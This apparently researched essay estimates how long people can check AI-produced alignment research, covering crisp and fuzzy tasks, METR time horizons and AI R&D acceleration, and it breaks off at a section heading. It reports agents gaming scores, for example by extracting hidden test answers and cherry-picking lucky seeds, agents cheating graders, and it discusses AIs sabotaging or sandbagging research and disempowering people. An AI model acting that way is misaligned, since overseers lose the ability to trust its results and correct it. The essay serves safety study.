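# How Long People Will Be Able to Check AI Systems' Alignment Research

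## What is being checked, and when the period starts and ends

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. It includes training methods, tests for deception and other bad behaviour, tools for examining a model's internal workings, and arguments about how future systems will act. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now write much of the code, run many of the experiments and propose some of the ideas, while people judge the results.

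The checkable period is the time during which AI can do useful alignment research and people can still tell whether that research is right. People who discuss it often have different starting and ending events in mind, so they can disagree about its length while agreeing about everything else.

### An example of the work and the checking

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. It describes an experiment in which AI agents worked almost without direction on an open alignment problem, how to use a small, weak model to train a larger, stronger one. This problem stands in for a future one, in which people will have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model labels examples, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, and gets many of them wrong. The strong model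 learns from those labels, and a good method lets it perform better than the weak one.

The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, and a student trained by the new method is right 75% of the time, the PGR is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97.

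A person checking the 0.97 can easily rerun the code, and this catches some problems. Some agents had tried many random starting points, kept the model that scored best by luck and used it to train the next one. A rerun with fresh starting points would expose gains made this way. Inspecting the data and logs catches more. On mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also extracted hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

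Someone then has to judge what the result implies. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on datasets the agents had not optimised for. One method worked on both mathematics and code, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, which is within noise. They suspect that they set up that test too narrowly, and they may be right. But rerunning the experiments can't settle whether a high score on two small models is good evidence about supervising a system smarter than any person. For now the researchers can understand the agents' ideas, and checking them takes far less time than inventing them would have. They expect that agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify if training rewards only the score.

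### Crisp and fuzzy tasks, unaided and assisted checking

Rerunning the code is a different kind of task from judging what it shows. A crisp task, such as proving a stated theorem or writing code for a specified experiment, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, and treats it as a spectrum.

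Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Nobody can write down exact rules for what a bus looks like, but anyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that alignment research has many such tasks, and that serious errors will therefore pass review. Crisp tasks also tend to involve fuzzy choices. An agent that attacks a model to provoke bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. A reviewer who looks only at the final count of failures accepts all those decisions without checking them.

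People can judge the research alone (unaided checking) or with AI critiques, summaries or debates (assisted checking). Chen, Wen and Kirchner used assisted checking in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They had Claude look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A Claude model then read the roughly 1,600 transcripts of this work and flagged attempts at cheating in 39. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to mention misbehaviour in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. Assisted checking can therefore remain possible long after unaided checking no longer is, but only while the assistant stays reliable, so anyone estimating the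 checkable period has to specify which kind of checking they mean.

### The plan that makes the length matter

In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a smaller goal than fully solving alignment, which was to build an AI system aligned and able enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. He called it an "alignment MVP", after the software industry's "minimum viable product". The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and an automated researcher would let it make progress by spending money on computing. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. Leike also argued that judging ideas is often easier than inventing them, so a researcher who could not have come up with a good idea might still pick it out of a hundred that a model offers. He warned that such a system would probably speed up ordinary machine-learning work too,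 perhaps more than alignment work, because the two are very similar day to day.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed the proposal in his 2025 essay "Can we safely automate alignment research?". His target was AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argued that building such a system is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence directly, they could therefore also build the automated researcher, and it would help them with the rest of the work. The automated researcher might be within reach even if they could not build the superintelligence directly.

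Most of the essay concerns ways this can fail. The AIs may scheme, sabotaging the research or holding back their best work. AIs that are not scheming may still produce work that people approve even though it isn't good enough, because people cannot evaluate it well enough. There may be too few examples of good alignment research to train on, or nobody may do the dull engineering needed to automate any particular job. A company that gets its automated researcher may have too little time to use it, or may give it too little computing power. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can test, and less so about conceptual work that people can assess only by thinking it over.

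Leike argued that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, good proposals from human colleagues will also fail to win adoption. Carlsmith's essay partly answers this by pointing out that a person who reads a colleague's paper also knows something about how it was produced, in particular that the colleague was probably trying to get it right. This background evidence is weaker for an AI that was rewarded in training for gaining approval, so the reader has to rely more on the paper itself. Critics add that omissions are harder to check than claims, because a reader can verify a flaw that a model points out but learns much less from a model's report that nothing is missing.

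Leike returned to the plan in *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that people could still read and understand what models produce, and that a human-level automated researcher was in sight. He expects people to be able to follow such a system's work, since alignment research is their own field. He also reported that his team had spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. To get around this, he proposes making alignment progress measurable wherever possible and letting the AIs optimise the measures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this works for part of the research, but somebody must still decide how much they can learn from a measure about a system nobody can safely test in the real situation.

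Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and risk, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to use AI more and more in their safety work. She said this creates a trade-off, because checking everything slows the work down, while ceasing to check gives the AIs the power to take over. According to Carlsmith, people don't have to stop checking when an automated researcher becomes as good as the best human researchers, because they can still evaluate its work. Deference, which means relying on an AI's judgement where people can no longer check it, comes later. How much later depends on how long the checkable period lasts.

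### Three milestones

Estimates of the checkable period use forecasters' labels for levels of AI ability as markers. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts on almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is much better than the best people at almost all of these tasks.

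The exact definitions matter because forecasts use the same name for different levels of ability. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario from 2025, a SAR had to do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) dropped the requirements for extra speed and many copies. Using 1% of a company's computing power, its SAR has to automate coding, and to choose and interpret experiments as well as the company would if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one. AI will meet this lower standard sooner. The same model counts a system as TED-AI if, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. For superintelligence, the system's lead over the best people must be twice the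 best people's lead over the median professional.

None of these labels refers to alignment research in particular. A SAR is very good at making AI more capable, where benchmarks quickly show whether an idea worked. It might be much less useful on questions that have no benchmark. Anyone who starts the checkable period at SAR is assuming that AI becomes good at both kinds of work at the same time.

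### Choosing a start and an end

On a generous definition, the period starts when AI matches experts at designing and running experiments to improve a score that people have set. By that standard it has begun, at least for some problems. The weak-to-strong result is one example. Another is the August experiment, in which Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception benchmarks. Methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers closed 20%, but the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, and Anthropic does not treat the figures as a straight comparison. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of its safety gap within 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

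A strict start is when AI matches experts at the whole research job. In those experiments, people chose the problems and the measures of success. Bowkis and colleagues sketch how the division of labour would shift. Early on, people would set the targets and assemble the evidence into a verdict on whether the next model is safe. Later, the AIs would invent new measures and lines of research and draft more and more of that verdict, while people reviewed the results, much as a funding body does with its grants. The generous start is more useful for estimating how much AI labour can go into safety before checking fails, and the strict one for asking whether AI could solve the hardest parts of alignment under human supervision.

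The end is harder to choose, because checking can fail in at least three ways.

- **People miss serious errors.** Reviewers read the work, think they understand it and approve a false conclusion. This has always happened with human research, so the end event needs a threshold, for example that reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors that would reverse a paper's conclusion. A company can measure this by planting errors. In real work nobody notices the day on which it crosses the line.
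- **People cannot read enough of the output.** They could judge any single piece, but there are too many. A growing backlog makes this failure visible, unless reviewers hide it by skimming. It depends on how many copies of the AI a company runs and how many reviewers it employs, as well as on ability.
- **People cannot follow the arguments.** The work may rest on concepts that have no human equivalent. Leike compares the situation to improving a score on an evaluation that one can neither look inside nor fully trust.

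An estimator can define each of these for unaided or for assisted checking, which makes six possible ends before anyone has picked a threshold.

The single timeline below shows the effect of the choice. Its months are invented, and each failure of checking in it is a failure by unaided reviewers.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI matches experts at running experiments |
| 10 | AI produces more than reviewers can read |
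| 18 | AI matches experts at the whole research job |
| 18 | Reviewers begin to miss serious errors at the chosen rate |
| 24 | AI becomes able to disempower people despite precautions |
| 30 | Reviewers can no longer follow the arguments |

Subtracting the month of the start from the month of the end gives the length of the period:

| Start | End: too much to read | End: missed errors | End: arguments too hard |
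|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | 10 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Whole research job | −8 months | 0 months | 12 months |

All six figures describe the same history, so two people could agree on every date in it and still disagree about the checkable period, with one reporting that it lasts two and a half years and the other that it never happens. A negative figure means that checking failed before AI became useful in the chosen sense. The usable time is then zero, but the size of the shortfall is worth recording because it shows how much later checking would have to fail for any period to exist. If the figure is −8 months, more reviewers or a slower flow of output would have to delay the end by more than eight months. A cautious estimator who ends the period at whichever failure comes first should use the smallest figure in the row.

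The order in which the ends come is also a guess. If a company runs only a few copies of its AI, its reviewers might never have too much to read, and they would first encounter an argument they cannot follow.

### The "sweet spot" is a different interval

The event at month 24 relates to Carlsmith's "sweet spot", which is easy to confuse with the checkable period. In an essay on "AI for AI safety", his term for using AI labour to make AI development safer, he defines the sweet spot as the range in which frontier AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. He thinks a limited willingness to slow AI development is best used within this range, where the extra time yields the most useful AI labour, though he grants that plans to race ahead and slow down at the last moment deserve suspicion.

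The checkable period ends when people can no longer tell good research from bad, whereas the sweet spot ends when AI gains a real option of taking power. Hacking, persuasion and the ability to act in many places at once could help an AI take power, but they don't make a research paper harder to read. In the invented timeline, the sweet spot ends at month 24, and people can still follow every argument the AI writes for six more months. During those months the AI could overpower them, so their safety depends on it not being motivated to. Carlsmith calls this condition the "spicy zone".

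The ability to check a system's research can also end before the ability to contain the system. Good computer security, close monitoring and isolation from the outside world might contain it long after its research has become unreadable. In the same timeline, reviewers start to miss serious errors at month 18, six months before the sweet spot ends. The AI still cannot take over, but its advice on how to train its successor may be wrong and nobody can tell. People who act on that advice could build a dangerous system.

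Carlsmith is unsure that there will be a useful sweet spot. AI might become dangerous before it becomes very helpful. The sweet spot might be so narrow, relative to the speed of progress, that developers pass through it in weeks. Or people might spend a long time in it without getting good safety work out of the AIs, which would be partly a failure to check that work well.

### A date is not a length

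Most published forecasts give dates, not lengths of time. If a forecast puts superintelligence in 2034, the years until then are the time left to prepare. The period in which people can check AI's alignment research may start late in those years and end before 2034.

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the *AI Futures Model*, estimated both when an automated coder would arrive and how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. His median date for the automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow in less than a year and a 60% chance that it would follow in less than three. His date is thus uncertain by more than half a century, but he thinks the period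 is more likely than not to last under three years. Cotra combines a fairly late date with a short period. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of her interview, she expects AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s and things to move fast after that.

A little arithmetic shows how this can be. If S is the date of the start and E the date of the end, the length is L = E − S, and its spread depends on whether the two dates move together:

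Var(L) = Var(S) + Var(E) − 2 Cov(S, E)

If anything that delays the start of the period delays the end by the same amount, the covariance between the two dates cancels most of the uncertainty about the gap, so a forecaster can be unsure of both dates but fairly sure of the time between them. For a related reason, subtracting the median start date from the median end date can mislead. For example, suppose the period is equally likely to run from 2028 to 2033, from 2030 to 2031, or from 2032 to 2033. The median start is 2030 and the median end is 2033, which are three years apart, but the median length is one year.

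An earlier forecast does not necessarily mean a shorter checkable period. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the project's forecasters, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That cut the time to prepare by more than a year, but the end of the checkable period may have moved earlier as well. Still, in the *AI Futures Model*, the simulations in which AI arrives early also tend to be those in which it then improves fastest, so an earlier date is some evidence of a shorter period. Kokotajlo doubts this link. He suggests that if AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated so much computing power that the last stage of progress could go extremely quickly.

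The length of the period depends on how much AI ability has to improve between its start and its end, and on how fast it improves. Suppose the start and the end each correspond to a level of AI ability, and getting from one to the other would take two years at a steady rate of progress. If AI has made its own development four times as fast by the time the period starts, the period will last six months, whichever decade it starts in.

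## Measuring the pace of AI progress by the length of tasks it can do

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, called the AI's 50% time horizon. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so the pace can be summarised by their doubling time.

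This measure turns a gap in ability into a length of time, which is what an estimate of the checkable period needs. If the period starts when the horizon reaches H₁ and ends when it reaches H₂, and the doubling time D stays constant, then its length is

L = D × log₂(H₂ ÷ H₁)

METR's work supplies D. It does not supply H₂, the horizon at which people can no longer check what the AI produces.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

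METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), combined two existing collections with 66 new short tasks. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, the longest of which take people about 30 hours.

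The human times come from skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, whom METR pays to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people typically attempt each task. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR could not get a valid time this way for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

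These people start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Someone who already knew the code would usually be quicker, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do what an experienced employee does in two hours. It also doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR then runs the AI six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

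ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task and t is how long the task takes a human. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon satisfies log₂(t) = α ÷ β. When p is 80%, the odds of success are four to one and the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon satisfies log₂(t) = (α − 1.39) ÷ β.

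Suppose an AI's results give α = 4.2 and β = 0.7, with t in minutes:

| Human time | log₂(t) | α − β × log₂(t) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 8 | −1.4 | 20% |

This AI has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This gap explains why a model can look impressive on a benchmark and still disappoint at work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, could do some tasks that take experts hours but was reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes. Even at its 80% horizon, a model fails about one task in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

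A 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can mean that the AI succeeds half the time on every such task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. The actual pattern is between the two. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. If repeated runs on a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. Six attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of six different tasks.

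METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. The doubling time is the time over which the horizon doubles along this line.

### Faster doubling, and a suite that ran out of hard tasks

METR's published doubling time has roughly halved in under two years.

| Published | Basis | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
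| January 2026 | Models since 2023, enlarged suite | About 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models, longer tasks added | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The faster figure comes mainly from looking at newer models, although the mix of tasks also affects the trend. The seven-month figure averages over the whole period since 2019, and Kwa and colleagues had already noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

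The enlarged suite soon had too few hard tasks. To find where a curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the AI usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. If the suite in the example above had contained nothing longer than 16 minutes, the AI would have succeeded at least 80% of the time at every length, and the 64-minute horizon would have been an extrapolation from shorter tasks. By February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the new suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added a notice that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The suite has only a few longer tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks.

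Horizon estimates had become very uncertain by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

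METR published its next round of measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new suite that adds tasks that would take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The article takes both numbers from The Information and gives no margin of error for either. It adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so METR has gone past the 16-hour ceiling largely by estimating how long people would take instead of timing them.

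Cotra's forecasts offer a rough check on the faster trend. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. She calculated that the long-run trend would bring it to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. By November, the longest measured horizon was about 40 hours. That is three doublings in ten months, or one every 3.3 months. The exact rate is uncertain because the January and November measurements come from different task suites, but doubling every seven months would have left the horizon well short of 40 hours.

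### Extrapolating from a 40-hour horizon

Taking a work week as 40 hours, a work month as 167 hours and a work year as 2,000 hours, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 4.3 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work month | 2.1 | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| Work year | 5.6 | 20 months | 24 months | 40 months |

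If people could check research until AI had a work-year horizon, they would have between 20 months and a little over three years from today. The choice of doubling time alone changes this estimate by a factor of two.

The timing of the period also depends on the required reliability. With the slope in the earlier example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or two doublings behind. An AI with a 50% horizon of a work month would have an 80% horizon of about a work week. If AI research becomes useful only at 80% reliability, the period starts about seven months later at the fastest rate in the table. If the end also depends on 80% reliability, it moves by the same amount and the period stays the same length.

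The table assumes a constant doubling time, but there are arguments for a change in either direction. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an early-2026 analysis of the January suite, expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It explained that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once that training takes up a sizeable share of total computing power, they can no longer increase it so quickly. The November figures show no slowdown yet, although the forecast period has another year left.

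The argument for acceleration is that an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time never reaches. So if AI does reach that level, the doublings must at some point start to come faster. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The work-year horizon then arrives after about 16 months instead of 20, and the whole infinite series of doublings takes 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months. Existing data barely constrain the 10% figure, but over a few years it affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

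### Is the trend real?

The exponential trend does not come from the logistic curve, according to Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley. Some sceptics suspect that it does, because a curve fitted to the logarithm of task length would naturally give growth that looks steady on a logarithmic chart. But METR fits each AI's curve to its successes and failures without using its release date, and the straight line appears only when the resulting horizons are plotted by release date. If models had stopped improving in 2024, the same method would have given a flat line from then on.

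(METR also uses the word "logistic" in a separate argument, about whether progress over time will follow an S-curve and level off. It sees no sign of levelling off so far, and it points out that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so the data cannot show where a ceiling would be.)

A weaker form of the objection holds. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting one flexible curve, common to all 26 AIs, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but it is almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are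 tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's method on all 12 scores they used. The correction mostly changes the horizons of models from around the time of GPT-4. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes the 40-hour starting point.

The conversion between ability and task length matters more for forecasts, and nobody knows its shape beyond about 30 hours. If it has another flat stretch between a work week and a work month, the horizon could pass through that stretch in one or two model releases without much gain in ability. If it gets steeper, the horizon could stall while AI keeps improving at the same rate. Forecasters who extend the line to a work year assume that neither will happen.

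Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. If he is right, the question of whether AI progress is speeding up has no clear answer. Measuring tasks by how long they take people avoids part of this problem, since 80 hours is twice 40. But to estimate how long people will be able to check AI systems' alignment research, equal steps in the time horizon must also correspond to equal steps in whatever makes work hard to check, and nothing in METR's data guarantees that.

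#### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

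Both results follow from the logarithmic scale. If every estimate of how long a task takes a human is too short by the same factor, the whole line moves up without changing its slope. This changes the date of each horizon but not the time between two horizons. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the fastest rate, so the work-month horizon might be three or 12 months away instead of seven. The error doesn't affect an estimate of the checkable period if the start and end are both points on METR's scale, but it does if the start is "now" and the end is a fixed number of hours.

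An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which METR's public data can't rule out. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and true progress would be faster than METR reports. Estimated times could bias the trend the other way. Suppose tasks that METR estimates at five hours do take five, but tasks it estimates at 40 hours take only 20. A reported rise from five hours to 40 would then be two doublings instead of three, and a reported doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 5.4. Because most of the November times are estimates, this seems a more serious worry than anything about the logistic curve.

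#### Other bars for success

People also fail at long tasks, so requiring a fixed 50% success rate may hold AIs to a higher standard than people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest task at which an AI is at least as reliable as METR's human participants. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same years. The paper projects human-level horizons for roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

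The faster rate is partly a matter of geometry. The new horizon is the point where the AI's success curve crosses the human one:

log₂(t) = (α_AI − α_human) ÷ (β_AI − β_human)

As the AI's success rate falls with task length at closer to the same rate as people's, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves towards infinity. Near that point, a small improvement can add months or years to this horizon. The horizon is a good indicator of how close AI is to human reliability on these tasks, but its doubling time is a poor basis for extrapolation.

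Data from inside AI companies suggest much slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their models perform on real work. He estimates a horizon at 80% success of roughly 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates converted to METR's scale from a broad benchmark index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

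A gap between benchmark and workplace performance would lengthen the doubling time only if it widened, so the slow growth is the more important of his findings, though it covers only four months. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate even as ability rises. The 80% threshold is also demanding for real work, because some requests are impossible. If 15% are, the AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam replies to this and other criticisms.

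METR reports that agents do worse on messy tasks and expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. In alignment research, the 3.6-month figure is most credible for writing code to a clear specification. For other alignment work, it probably overstates the pace of progress, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Doing a task and checking it

METR's method removes almost all the difficulty of checking by using crisp tasks, which have clear criteria that a program can score. Scoring a 30-hour task this way is about as easy as scoring a two-minute one. A rising horizon therefore shows that AI can do longer tasks of this kind, but not whether people could have judged the results without the program.

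METR still has to do some checking by hand. AI agents sometimes cheat the scoring program, so METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then examine. Even when an agent doesn't cheat, the program can pass work that a person would reject. When METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program, the agents' performance fell substantially. The horizon would be shorter if success meant work that a careful reviewer accepts.

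To estimate how long people will be able to check AI's work from the length of tasks it can do, an estimator has to assume that reviewers catch a smaller share of serious errors in work that takes humans longer to do, and that someone can measure this decline. Let K be the length of work in which reviewers catch half of the serious errors. If the checkable period ends when the AI's horizon H reaches K, and H doubles every D months, the time left is D × log₂(K ÷ H). With H at 40 hours, K at 2,000 hours and D at 3.6 months, this gives the 20 months in the table. But the 2,000 hours is an invented figure, and METR's tests do not measure K.

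K may not be a single number. A mathematician might need a year to find a proof that a computer can check in seconds, and for that work K is very large. But K may be less than an afternoon when a researcher spends an afternoon writing a page on what an experiment shows about a future model, because nobody may be able to confirm the page until that model exists. K may also be lower for an AI that learned in training to win approval than for a human colleague.

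Even if we knew K, we could not tell from it when reviewers would have too much to read, because METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

K also need not stay still. With assisted checking, better AI gives reviewers better critiques and summaries, so K may rise along with H. If K doubles every D_K months, and D_K is longer than D, the time left becomes

L = log₂(K ÷ H) ÷ (1/D − 1/D_K)

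Suppose K is again 2,000 hours and H is 40, with H doubling every 3.6 months and K every 7.2. The time left is about 41 months, twice as long as with a fixed K. If K doubles as fast as H, the AI's horizon never reaches K. To estimate D_K, someone would have to run the planted-error test on research of different lengths and repeat it with each new generation of AI assistants.

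## Modelling how AI speeds up its own development

A constant doubling time makes sense if the effort put into improving AI grows steadily. Once AI does much of that work itself, better AI adds to the research effort, which speeds up further improvement. Estimating how long people will be able to check alignment research therefore requires establishing how much AI already speeds up its own development, and whether the effect will grow.

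### The pace at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from inside one company and is reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

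METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values between 1.1 and 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger, or Anthropic may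 tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Unreleased internal models rule out that reading, but not a combination of a jump and faster progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter who replotted METR's graph, found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. A jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, so only the faster rate shortens the time between two future milestones.

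METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it, though other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Readers mostly have to take this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

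Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This may be the most important gap for the checkable period, because a faster pace shortens that period and only the share of AI labour that goes to safety could make up for it.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

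The 3.6-month doubling time for task length comes from recent models, so it already includes much of the acceleration from AI speeding up its own development. Halving it to account for that acceleration would count the same effect twice. Further acceleration could still shorten the period in which people can check AI systems' alignment research.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

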